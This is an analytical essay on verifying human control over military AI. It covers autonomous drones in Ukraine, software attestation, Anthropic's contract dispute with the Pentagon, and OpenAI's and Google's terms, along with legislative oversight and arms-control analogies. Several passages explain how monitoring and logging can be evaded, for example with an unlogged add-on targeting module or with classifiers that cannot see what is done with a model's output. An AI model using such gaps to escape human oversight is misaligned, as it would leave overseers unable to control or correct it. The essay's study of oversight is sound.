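Civil aviation solved several of these problems long ago. An airliner carries one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound, both separate from the systems they monitor and built to survive a crash. Under international rules, the country where an accident happens normally investigates it, and the home countries of the aircraft's designer, manufacturer and operator may take part. The purpose is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, so crews and airlines have less reason to hide things. These rules do not cover military aircraft.

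The cockpit recording may be the most useful part to copy. When two pilots discuss a warning, the recording preserves evidence of what they noticed and what they thought it meant, which a log of switch positions lacks. In a targeting cell, a recording could show whether anyone questioned the lorry's label before the approval. It would not help when someone works alone and silently, and staff who feared punishment might stop talking.

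Kelly's bill also borrows from aviation's safety reporting systems by requiring a central record of incidents. It would include cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent but nobody attacked it. Those near misses are some of the best evidence that human oversight works, and a record limited to attacks would omit them.

Even flight recorders can stop early. Both recorders on the Jeju Air Boeing 737 that crashed in South Korea in December 2024 stopped about four minutes before the crash.

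The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the companies that supply and use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the log must include when someone used the system, which database it searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. An investigator would want similar records from Lavender, but also a log of what the verifier looked at and for how long, which the Act does not require.

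The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same face-recognition software to police and to an army would still have to build in logging for the police. It is therefore hard to defend the exclusion by arguing that such logs are technically impossible, though a military log would need much stronger protection against theft.

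### Drones that finish the attack alone

A perfect record of one attack shows only how the weapon behaved that day, so it cannot prove that the weapon has no other mode. Similarly, a film of someone driving a car by hand does not prove that the car has no autopilot. Gubrud and Altmann call it virtually impossible to verify that software contains no autonomous option.

Drones in Ukraine show how small the difference can be. Many are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed, and jamming often cuts that feed near the end of the flight. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes the usual remedy, last-mile targeting. The pilot selects a soldier, bunker or vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and the drone keeps flying towards it after the link fails. One pilot told Reuters that a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent Russian tank would have been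 impossible without such help (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025).

A person has chosen the target here, so this is not an autonomous weapon system in the usual sense. But a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, and nobody can call it off if the link is down. The console's record also ends when the link drops, so if the software lost the tank behind some trees and picked up an ambulance on the other side, the console's record would be the same as for a correct hit. The drone's own data would probably burn with it.

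Simple versions follow a patch of pixels. Newer software can recognise the vehicle again after it passes through shadows or trees, according to the Kyiv Independent, and the supplier reported that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80% in preliminary results. Software that can find a particular tank again already has much of the capability needed to find any tank. An update could make the drone attack the object that looks most like a tank if the link fails before the pilot has selected anything. The drone could then attack a target that no person had selected, using the same camera, computer and motors. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that autonomy may be "just a setting" on a weapon that people otherwise operate remotely.

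Ukraine may already have used such a mode. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company, described a 2024 trial in which drones in "Terminator Mode" attacked whatever they found in an area near the front. The team had no link to the drones and no video, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Tom's Hardware reported that piloted drones later inspected the area, and the team concluded that the ten drones had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit a truck. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the account as unconfirmed. According to the article, the trial was a one-off, and Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

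If the account is true, the public learned of the trial two years later because a manufacturer talked about it. Even if Ukraine had kept honest, sealed records of every piloted attack in those two years, those records would not have revealed the trial.

Hardware can sometimes help show whether a drone attacked autonomously. *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Russia has a version of its Molniya attack drone with a camera and an onboard computer but no control antenna. Anyone who recovers one can see that no operator could have intervened by radio. Kallenborn considers a missing receiver strong evidence of autonomy, and a missing AI chip strong evidence against it. But even without a receiver, a person could have chosen a particular target by loading pictures of it before launch. A drone with both a receiver and an AI chip could have attacked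 autonomously or under an operator's control.

### Which software was installed?

Altmann objects to inspecting software in advance because a state could upload a different version after the inspectors left. A check at every attack would be harder to evade. A security chip can calculate a hash of the software as it loads and sign it with a key that never leaves the chip. If a checker first sends a random number for the chip to sign along with the hash, the force cannot reuse an old signature. If the engagement record includes the signed hash, an investigator can tell whether the weapon was running the version that the testers and lawyers had approved.

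In the lorry case, that would help investigators decide whether to look into who installed an unapproved update or how an approved one was tested. Kelly's Senate bill would require new checks after a "significant" software update, and Schiff's would require them when the algorithms "materially differ". Hashes would give auditors a complete list of versions to ask about, but a hash changes as much for a corrected spelling as for a new way of choosing targets, so someone would still have to examine each change.

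Proving which version is installed also doesn't show what the software can do. If the approved version contains an autonomous mode, the hash will match whether or not the mode is on, unless the chip also measures the settings. And the chip checks only its own computer. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes separate autonomy software that developers can add to many kinds of drone, and the Kyiv Independent mentions vision modules that cost about $70. A crew could wire one of these modules between the camera and the flight controls, and the main computer might still report the approved version.

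It can be even harder to establish which version of decision-support software was in use when a supplier runs the model on its own servers. Wei and Shu warn that a supplier's update can change a model's errors or its willingness to handle certain requests, and they want armed forces to be able to keep using a version or return to an earlier one. A force without a copy of the model cannot hash it. It can log the version name that the supplier provides, but has to trust that the supplier changed the name whenever it changed the model.

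## Can suppliers, legislatures or investigators check from outside?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually see what its customers type, so it might notice if an army used the model to fire weapons without human review. Legislators can demand documents from ministries, and reporters can find officers who are willing to talk. All three have some independence from the armed forces, but none of them can directly observe what happens in the operations room.

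### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for them were looser than its commercial ones but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

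Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. The Pentagon held that the military and the law, not a private company, should determine how the software is used. Under Secretary Emil Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic had said the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits.

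The Pentagon has a point about who should decide, because an officer in a battle can't wait for a company to respond, and voters can remove a government but not a supplier. But whether a model is reliable enough to control a weapon is a technical question, and its developer may well know more about that than the buyer. The Pentagon's directive requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons, so it would have done better to answer Amodei with test results than with a deadline.

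Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline anyway, for 27 February 2026. Anthropic refused the day before it expired, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the California court set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the court held that the 2018 law behind that designation does not require a bad motive. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former officials supported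 it in a brief, warning that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent reported in October 2026. The court had not decided by 20 November, and the exclusion still stands. On that date, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

### A limit that the supplier could not check

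The lawsuits showed that Anthropic had no way of knowing whether the Pentagon kept to the two limits. The company could not read the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. If a unit had connected Claude to a weapon that chose its own targets, Anthropic might have learned about it from news reports. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the limits purely contractual.

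The military version of Claude included software that recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores. An inspector with the right clearance could ask for them. The scores might show that someone had asked about an autonomous weapon, but they would not show whether an officer had examined the targets that Claude suggested to a human analyst.

In one case described in the court papers, an Anthropic executive did ask a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to the use. Michael nevertheless cited the episode as a reason to doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working.

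Nobody outside the conversation knows whether the executive was objecting or just curious. Either way, other suppliers now have a reason not to ask. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority in Washington thought Anthropic still had considerable power over Claude, because it trains each new version and the Pentagon cannot use an old one forever. That is true, and a supplier could train a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the supplier learns nothing from a refusal if it can't see the prompt, and the user can switch to a model that complies.

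### The terms that OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's announcement and published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026). Google signed an agreement in April. Its contract is classified, and some of the reported terms come from an anonymous source, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

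| | Anthropic's former terms | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Military use within a usage policy | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited for lethal use | The model may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | The model "should not be used" for them without appropriate human oversight and control |
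| Safety settings | Anthropic trained the model but could not intervene after delivery | OpenAI keeps control of them | Google must help change them at the government's request |
| What the company can see | No prompts | Use of its cloud service, by its own account | Nothing on isolated networks, according to staff who opposed the deal |

OpenAI's clause on weapons applies only where another rule already requires human control, so it prohibits less than it seems to. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target. OpenAI says the contract keeps today's standards in force even if the policy changes later. That could soon matter, because the White House has ordered a revision of the directive. But the published extract dates the directive only in a sentence about testing, so an outside reader can't confirm that today's standards would continue to apply to the whole clause.

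Google's wording goes further by covering "autonomous weapons (including target selection)" (The Next Web), which could include some software that recommends targets. But Tom's Hardware reports that the contract gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (Axios, 2026, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*).

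More than 580 Google employees had asked the company to refuse such work. They argued that Google could not monitor or limit how the military used its models on a classified network cut off from the public internet, and Anthropic's experience supports their argument.

OpenAI claims to have solved this problem. It supplies its models only through a cloud service, where it runs its own safety software, including classifiers that sort requests into categories and can flag suspicious ones. It also has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. It says these arrangements will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, including the one against directing autonomous weapons.

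This improves on a contract that the supplier can't check, and it would probably catch a blatant request, but it would be much less useful for checking whether people review the model's output. Suppose a user asks the model to rank 50 vehicles in a set of drone images. The request looks the same whether an officer then studies each vehicle or a script sends the top ten to armed drones. OpenAI can observe what its model produces, but it would need access to the rest of the targeting system to learn what people do with the answer.

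OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which the contract doesn't allow. This is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but one with a working link could take instructions from a distant server. Jamming would make this unreliable. If cleared engineers saw a violation, secrecy rules would probably prevent them from describing it publicly. OpenAI could end the contract, but outsiders might not learn why.

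The contractor that builds the software officers use to approve targets may be the company best placed to observe human review, because that software could record which files officers opened and for how long. But the contractor depends on the Pentagon for its contract.

Suppliers can give more useful evidence about the model itself. They know how they trained it, where it fails and what they have not tested. Amodei's warning that Claude was not ready for autonomous warfare was evidence of this kind, and a legislator could ask every supplier for the same assessment in writing.

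### Reports to Congress and questions in Parliament

Legislatures can demand information that a supplier can only request. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that since the Pentagon updated Directive 3000.09 in 2023, officials had said little publicly about which weapons had gone through its senior review. Congress responded with Section 1066 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which requires the defence secretary to report to the congressional defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons by 31 December 2025 and every year after that. Each report must list the weapons approved, those granted a waiver and those still under review.

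The committees should be able to tell from these lists whether the Pentagon has been using its senior review or waiving it, which its public statements left unclear. The public may not find out, because the act allows a classified annex, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, a summary in a database of AI laws. Neither the Pentagon nor the committees appear to have published the first report, so outsiders cannot tell what it contains or whether it arrived on time.

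Even a complete report would leave out most of the systems in which people review a machine's recommendations, because semi-autonomous weapons and decision-support software like Claude don't need the senior review. A member of Congress could read the whole report, including the classified pages, and learn nothing about how officers checked targets in a war. Approval dates are also evidence about the conditions for oversight before a weapon enters service. To learn how people exercise that oversight in practice, the committees would have to ask for a measure such as the share of planted errors that reviewers caught.

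The Institute for Law & AI lists a new provision on waivers for autonomous weapons among the notable measures in the defence act for fiscal 2026. Wider limits on military AI had stalled in Congress by April 2026, although campaigners hoped to attach some to the next defence act.

In Britain, a temporary committee of the House of Lords spent most of 2023 taking evidence on AI in weapons from ministers, officers, lawyers and engineers. The government told the committee that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. But the government had no working definition of such a weapon, so nobody could check the assurance. In its report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee urged ministers to adopt a definition and give Parliament enough information to scrutinise policy, with established procedures to protect anything secret.

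The government declined to adopt a definition, but in September 2026 Britain joined the consensus in Geneva on a description of autonomous weapons. Members of Parliament can now ask whether any British system fits that description. Hearings still have limits, however. The Lords inquiry could expose a vague promise, but it had no power to test a system or watch anyone use one.

### What reporters learned about the war with Iran

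The American military used Claude during the 2026 war with Iran, but the public knows much more about the software than about the people who reviewed its output. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), which draws on the BBC's reporting, describes how Claude sorted satellite images and drone footage and helped to identify potential military targets. The military used Claude through Maven, an intelligence analysis system, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), which carries the BBC's Spanish report.

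Reporters could check one official timetable. In early March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, by early September. In September, officials acknowledged that only about 90% of classified work had moved to other models. Several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including in operations against Iran. The Pentagon then confirmed that it had stopped.

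So reporters could establish which model the military used, through which system, for what kind of work and until roughly when. That is a lot to learn about a classified programme, and it hadn't appeared in any official report. But it doesn't establish human review, because "helped to identify potential targets" would be accurate whether an analyst spent an hour checking each suggestion or someone approved a page of them in a minute.

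To tell these apart, reporters would need the approval logs or accounts from officers who had done the reviewing, as in the Lavender investigation. Anthropic could not have told them apart, because it had no access to the prompts. A Pentagon assurance that a human approved every strike would not be enough either, since nobody disputes that the approvals existed in the Lavender case.

Investigators who reached the farmhouse in the earlier example could photograph the burnt irrigation pipes, identify the bomb from its fragments and show that no rocket launcher had been there. This would prove that the attack hit the wrong target, but not whether the cause was the software, an out-of-date database, a careless analyst or a pilot who hit the wrong lorry.

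Courts, unlike reporters, can force a ministry to hand over documents. Much of what the public knows about Claude's military terms comes from emails and sworn statements in Anthropic's lawsuits. But those cases were about a contract, so the California judge could decide whether the Pentagon had treated Anthropic lawfully without examining how anyone chose a target.

People hit by a military strike have a much harder time in American courts. In 1998 US missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the US government had linked to chemical weapons. The owners sued, and in 2010 the full appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because it would have required judges to second-guess a military decision that the constitution leaves to the president and Congress. The same court was cautious even in a procurement dispute during the war with Iran. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's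 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court gave weight to the "active military conflict" when it refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion in April 2026.

### The moral crumple zone

When outsiders do find a failure, they tend to look for the person closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone", in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, an operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

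One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled it to close. The operators believed the valve had closed and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. Public accounts focused on their mistake, although the panel had misled them and their training had not prepared them for the situation.

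In a later case, a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A camera inside showed that the safety driver had been looking down for much of the journey. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

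The driver was partly at fault, so Elish's argument doesn't mean that operators are always innocent. The law of war also depends on people answering for their decisions, and a soldier who ignores an obvious ambulance on the screen should not be able to blame the software. Elish's argument is strongest when an organisation makes someone formally responsible without giving them enough time, information or authority, as when an officer must approve 200 targets in a shift.

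An officer who expects to be blamed has a reason to appear careful in the record, for instance by opening every attached report without reading it. Even a tamper-proof log would not show whether the officer had read the reports.

Fear of blame can also distort the decision. Suppose the system recommends striking a launcher, but the officer thinks there is a 60% chance that it is a harmless lorry. If investigators find out about one wrong strike in ten, approving the strike carries a 6% risk of blame (0.6 × 0.1). There is a 40% chance that the launcher is real, and if half of the real launchers that are spared later fire at friendly troops, rejecting the strike carries a 20% risk of blame (0.4 × 0.5). The officer is therefore less likely to be blamed for approving the strike, even though it is probably a mistake. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is plausible because an army usually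 hears about its own casualties sooner than about foreign civilian casualties.

Commanders have a different incentive, because they decide how many targets a unit must produce, how many people review them and how high a score the software must give before it recommends an attack. A log that records only the final approval omits those decisions and lets commanders name the reviewer when asked who was responsible. The supplier benefits too, because a reviewer's error is easier to explain to customers than an error by the model.

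Legislators, courts and reporters can reduce these incentives by asking for records of the commander's choices as well as the operator's. The commander's records include staffing rosters, daily target quotas, changes to the software's threshold and the results of tests on reviewers. The officer on duty rarely controls any of these, so they have little opportunity to alter them. These records would also show whether a more careful officer could have done the job under the same conditions.

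## Could one state verify human control in another state's forces?

A parliament can demand its own army's staffing rosters, but a foreign government has no such right unless a treaty grants one. Some arms-control treaties let foreign inspectors into even nuclear missile bases. Those treaties cover objects that a state can't easily hide or alter before inspectors arrive, but a state could much more easily arrange at short notice for inspectors to see a careful operator.

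### Counting missiles and chemicals

New START was the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, including those not deployed. Each country checked the other in four ways:

1. Twice a year, it received a declaration of how many missiles, launchers and bombers the other had, and where. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number.
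2. Between declarations, it received a notice when the other moved or destroyed one.
3. Its satellites watched the bases, and the treaty prohibited concealment that would interfere with this.
4. Up to 18 times a year, its inspectors visited a site at short notice. At a missile base they chose a missile, the host opened the nose, and they counted the warheads. The host could keep the warheads under covers, so the inspectors learned the number but not the design.

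Ten of the 18 yearly visits could go to bases with deployed weapons. Suppose a country had 400 missiles and had secretly put extra warheads on 20 of them. Ten random checks would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one of the 20, and 30 checks over three years would have about a 79% chance. The country could not remove the extra warheads in time, because the work is slow and the treaty restricted movements at a base once inspectors had named it.

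American and Russian inspectors made 328 visits under the New START treaty before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. Russia later refused to resume inspections, suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Its methods had worked well, but they depended on both governments continuing to allow them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By July 2023 its members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared, while inspectors watched. The inspectors also visit about 240 industrial plants a year. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, but none seems to have done so.

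Chemicals are a closer comparison than missiles, because many of them have peaceful uses. Chlorine purifies water, and the Chemical Weapons Convention treats it as a weapon only if someone intends to use it as one. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped to destroy. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on towns. They could do so without observing the air force's operations, because chlorine attacks leave gas cylinders, chemical residues and patients with particular injuries. The damage from a bomb does not show whether a person or a machine chose the target.

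### Where the method breaks down

Suppose a treaty let foreign inspectors spend ten unannounced shifts a year in a targeting cell. They would probably see officers opening every file and spending two minutes on each, even if those officers normally approve targets in 20 seconds. An officer can slow down as soon as an inspector walks in, whereas extra warheads stay on a missile while inspectors travel to the silo. If the cell ran three shifts a day, the visits would reveal very little about the other 1,085 shifts that year.

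Inspecting the weapon doesn't solve the problem either, since the same drone can often attack under a pilot's control or by itself. Much can also depend on the order. In the United Nations transcript for 4 September, the chair of the Geneva talks distinguished a particular formation, which staff have identified themselves, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. Identical munitions could be sent against "the armoured column at the bridge" and against "tanks". An inspector in the depot would have to establish what the software can do, and an investigator after the attack would have to see the order.

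It may not even be clear what a state should declare. Earlier Geneva drafts covered weapons and "functionally integrated" components. Sari explains in EJIL: Talk! that this included a launcher, which a missile needs to fire, but not a weather station whose data the missile can do without. The adopted text refers instead to weapons and components "operating together". The chair thought this meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a network, different sensors may find the target in successive attacks, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination will count as an autonomous weapon system. New START inspectors could compare a missile's number with a list, but a state can hardly list a combination of drone, radar and server that exists for 40 seconds.

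Secrecy is another obstacle, because inspectors of targeting software would often need the very information that the host wants to keep secret. New START's inspectors needed only the number of warheads, so the host could hide the design. But an inspector who learned that targeting software recognises rocket launchers mainly by their tubes would also know to hide the tubes. The host could keep the code to itself and let inspectors submit test images, but they would learn from every wrong answer what fools the software.

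Sometimes a state can make a prohibited use physically difficult and then show others the change. The United States welded metal sleeves into the attachment points for weapon pylons on its B-1B bombers and removed cable connectors so that the planes couldn't carry nuclear weapons, and Russian inspectors could look at the results. But Russia complained for years that it couldn't confirm similar conversions of B-52 bombers and submarine missile launchers. A drone maker could leave out the computer that recognises targets, but a crew could add a cheap one later. Few forces would also give up a part that lets a piloted drone complete its attack even when its signal is jammed.

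### What states would accept in September 2026

The Geneva drafts came closest to ordinary arms control in a clause that is no longer in the text. The December 2025 rolling text from the GGE on LAWS stated that countries "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Countries could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards. Foreign governments might then have asked how many weapons a country had kept and watched it destroy them, although the parties would first have had to agree which models the clause covered.

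Turkey objected that the law of war generally governs how forces use weapons. Bans on possessing them come from separate treaties, such as those on chemical weapons and cluster munitions. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair removed the clause on 3 September, explaining that "shall" sounded like treaty language and "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Armenia also wanted the text to cover the transfer of autonomous technology and the risk that it ends up in the wrong hands.

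The draft still had a sentence encouraging countries to exchange their legal review practices voluntarily, with allowances for national security and commercial secrets. Britain told the group that this sentence was the most valuable part of the clause, because exchanges would build international confidence in the standards that reviewers apply (United Nations transcript of 2 September). The United Arab Emirates insisted on keeping the exchange voluntary and the secrets protected. Britain might learn from such an exchange at what stage another country's lawyers examine a weapon and what they ask the engineers, but it would not learn what they concluded about any particular weapon.

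States disagreed more sharply over investigations. The December draft required "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents that may have broken the law, but it named no one outside the country to receive the reports. Russia called this an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs and wanted the whole paragraph deleted. Pakistan was puzzled by the objection, since the text called for "internal" mechanisms and prescribed no forum, institution or procedure. The United Nations transcript of that morning's session also records milder objections. The United States regarded such mechanisms as good practice, not a duty, and wanted "should" instead of "must". Turkey thought the paragraph had begun to dictate what institutions a country must have.

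Only a few delegations leaned toward the opposite view. Ukraine argued that the duty to suppress and investigate violations is not purely within a country's internal jurisdiction, and Peru was willing to accept deleting the word "internal". The chair had already clarified that the paragraph concerned a country's own use of autonomous weapons, not incidents caused by others. On 3 September the chair cut the paragraph down further to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters".

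On the day of adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the report should not be read as requiring countries to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A week later, at a meeting to prepare the November conference, Russia called human control an important means of complying with the law but said that states should decide its specific forms and methods. The transcript is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

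Turkey's refusal probably hinders a foreign checker less than Russia's. Source code might reveal that a weapon has an autonomous mode, but it wouldn't show how anyone used the weapon. But if each country chooses its own form of control, foreign governments have no common standard to check against. A force whose officers approve a page of targets at once could call that its national method. If every investigation stays internal, other countries can learn only what the suspected force chooses to tell them about a suspicious attack.

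### What states could show each other

More modest measures could still be useful. Diplomats call them confidence-building measures because they give other countries some evidence, though they aren't designed to detect every violation.

| Measure | What other states would learn | How a cheating state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared procedures | Who must approve an attack, and what that person must check first | Give its officers different orders in secret |
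| Demonstration of a weapon | What the operator sees, and how to call off an attack | Show a version that it does not use in war |
| Observed exercise | How a crew divides the work, and how many targets it handles | Send its best crew and slow the pace |
| Exchange of test methods | Whether the force knows how to measure its reviewers' performance | Describe tests that it never runs |
| Joint incident inquiry | What happened in one attack, and who approved it | Delay, or hand over selected records |
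| Limits on area, duration and target type | Whether certain attacks broke a stated limit | Blame a malfunction, or insist that a person directed the attack |

Declared procedures are useful when they are precise enough for a later witness to contradict, even though they are only words and look like the weakest of these. If a country has declared that analysts consult two independent sources before approving a target, an officer's account of 20-second approvals is evidence of a breach. The same account would not show a breach if the country had declared only that humans remain in control.

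New START also provided for exhibitions of new weapons, and in November 2019 Russia showed American inspectors its Avangard hypersonic glide vehicle. An exhibition of an autonomous weapon would be more useful if the visitors chose the test. They could let the munition start its attack on a dummy target and then, without warning, tell the operator to stop it. A success would prove that a person can stop that munition, but it would not rule out an autonomous mode, because the host could leave that mode switched off during the test.

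European countries have long observed each other's military exercises. The Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building rules that covers most of Europe, requires countries to invite observers to exercises involving at least 13,000 troops. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 for their Zapad exercise, while Western governments estimated several times as many. A rule requiring observers at exercises with more than 50 autonomous drones would encourage states to use no more than 50. Observers would still learn something from the operators' workload. If one operator supervised 30 drones in a relaxed exercise with observers watching, operators would probably not give each attack more attention in war.

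Exchanging test methods may be the best place to start, because a country gains from it even if its partner cheats. Suppose Britain explained how it plants errors among training recommendations without endangering anyone, and China explained how it keeps reviewers from recognising such tests. Both could improve their own oversight without revealing a target or a detection rate. If China never ran the tests, Britain would have lost almost nothing. The exchange would verify very little by itself, but two countries that used the same method could later compare results, which they can't do while each measures something different.

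Joint inquiries would reveal the most about what an operator did, particularly if the force had kept tamper-evident logs, but they are also the hardest to arrange. Additional Protocol I created a permanent international commission to investigate serious violations of the law of war, and more than 70 states accept its authority. Its only known inquiry came in 2017, after an explosion in eastern Ukraine killed a paramedic working with international monitors. Russia withdrew its acceptance two years later.

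Allies have a better record, and Britain's inquiry into the 2003 Tornado shootdown reported several failings that embarrassed the United States. A government that has lost aircrew can ask an ally hard questions and expect some answers, but a force that has killed an enemy's civilians has good reason to treat that enemy's questions as propaganda or spying.

### Limits that outsiders can see

A treaty could restrict what a weapon may do after launch instead of checking what an operator thought. The December draft listed limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements that a weapon may undertake by itself. The ICRC (2026) regarded the draft's specific measures on human judgement and control as practical operational guidance. The measures might also help foreign governments check compliance, because a breach can leave evidence outside the operations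 room.

A munition that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and carries fuel for 30 minutes can't strike more than 50 kilometres from its launch point without help from the wind. An inspector could measure the tank, and anyone who found wreckage 90 kilometres from the claimed launch point would know the owner had fitted a bigger tank or launched from somewhere else. If a treaty limited autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, a burnt-out civilian bus would be an immediate reason to suspect a violation. The number of engagements is easy to check for a munition that destroys itself in its first attack, but much harder for a gun or a swarm.

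Area limits need an extra step, because no commander will announce the location of an attack in advance. A force could give a third party a hash of each mission's limits before launch and disclose the limits months later. An inquiry could then compare those limits with the site of the wreckage.

A cheating state still has two good excuses. It can blame jamming or a broken sensor, which may be true. It can also claim that a pilot was flying the drone, so a limit on autonomous attacks did not apply. Applying the limit to every munition of that model, piloted or not, would remove the second excuse and make the rule much easier to verify. But it would also restrict attacks that a person had carefully chosen, and countries that rely on long-range piloted drones would probably refuse.

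These limits don't establish that anyone exercised judgement. An officer could launch a munition into a permitted area, for a permitted time and against a permitted type of target, without considering whether civilians live there. But the limits do reduce the number of things that can go wrong after such a launch. They also make it easier to exercise judgement, since a commander can assess conditions in one square kilometre over the next half hour but not in a whole province over the next day.

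### Is an unverifiable rule worthless?

Sceptics of a treaty have a serious historical case in the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969 and kept to the ban. The Soviet Union joined the convention but used it as cover while secretly expanding its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

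The same could happen with human control. Suppose two countries agree that a person must approve each drone attack, and one of them secretly switches to autonomous attacks whenever the enemy jams its radio links. Only the honest country then loses its drones to jamming. It is probably also the one with a free press and independent courts, so its own breaches are more likely to come out. Governments raise this concern in general terms. JURIST reported that at the November conference Russia cited its earlier paper arguing that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

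Supporters of a treaty point to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which has no standing inspectorate. Members report each year on their stockpiles and minefields, and campaigners publish their own annual survey. Members have nonetheless destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. In 2013 Yemen admitted that its forces had laid mines in 2011, which campaigners and journalists had already documented.

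The treaty is now in trouble. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it between December 2025 and February 2026, and in March ThePrint mentioned European withdrawals as part of the difficult background to the Geneva talks. The five left because they feared Russia, which never joined, not because they had caught other members cheating. This supports the sceptics' view of one-sided restraint, but it does not show that inspectors would have helped, since they cannot check a country outside the treaty.

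Mines are also easier to find than a missing human decision, because a mine stays in the ground for decades and a doctor can recognise the injury. The older rules of war are a closer comparison. Whether an attack respected distinction and proportionality depends on what a commander knew and intended, and no foreign inspector watches commanders decide. Nobody seriously proposes abolishing proportionality because other countries can't verify it. Armies often break the rules of war, but they also write them into manuals, employ lawyers to apply them, and sometimes prosecute their own soldiers.

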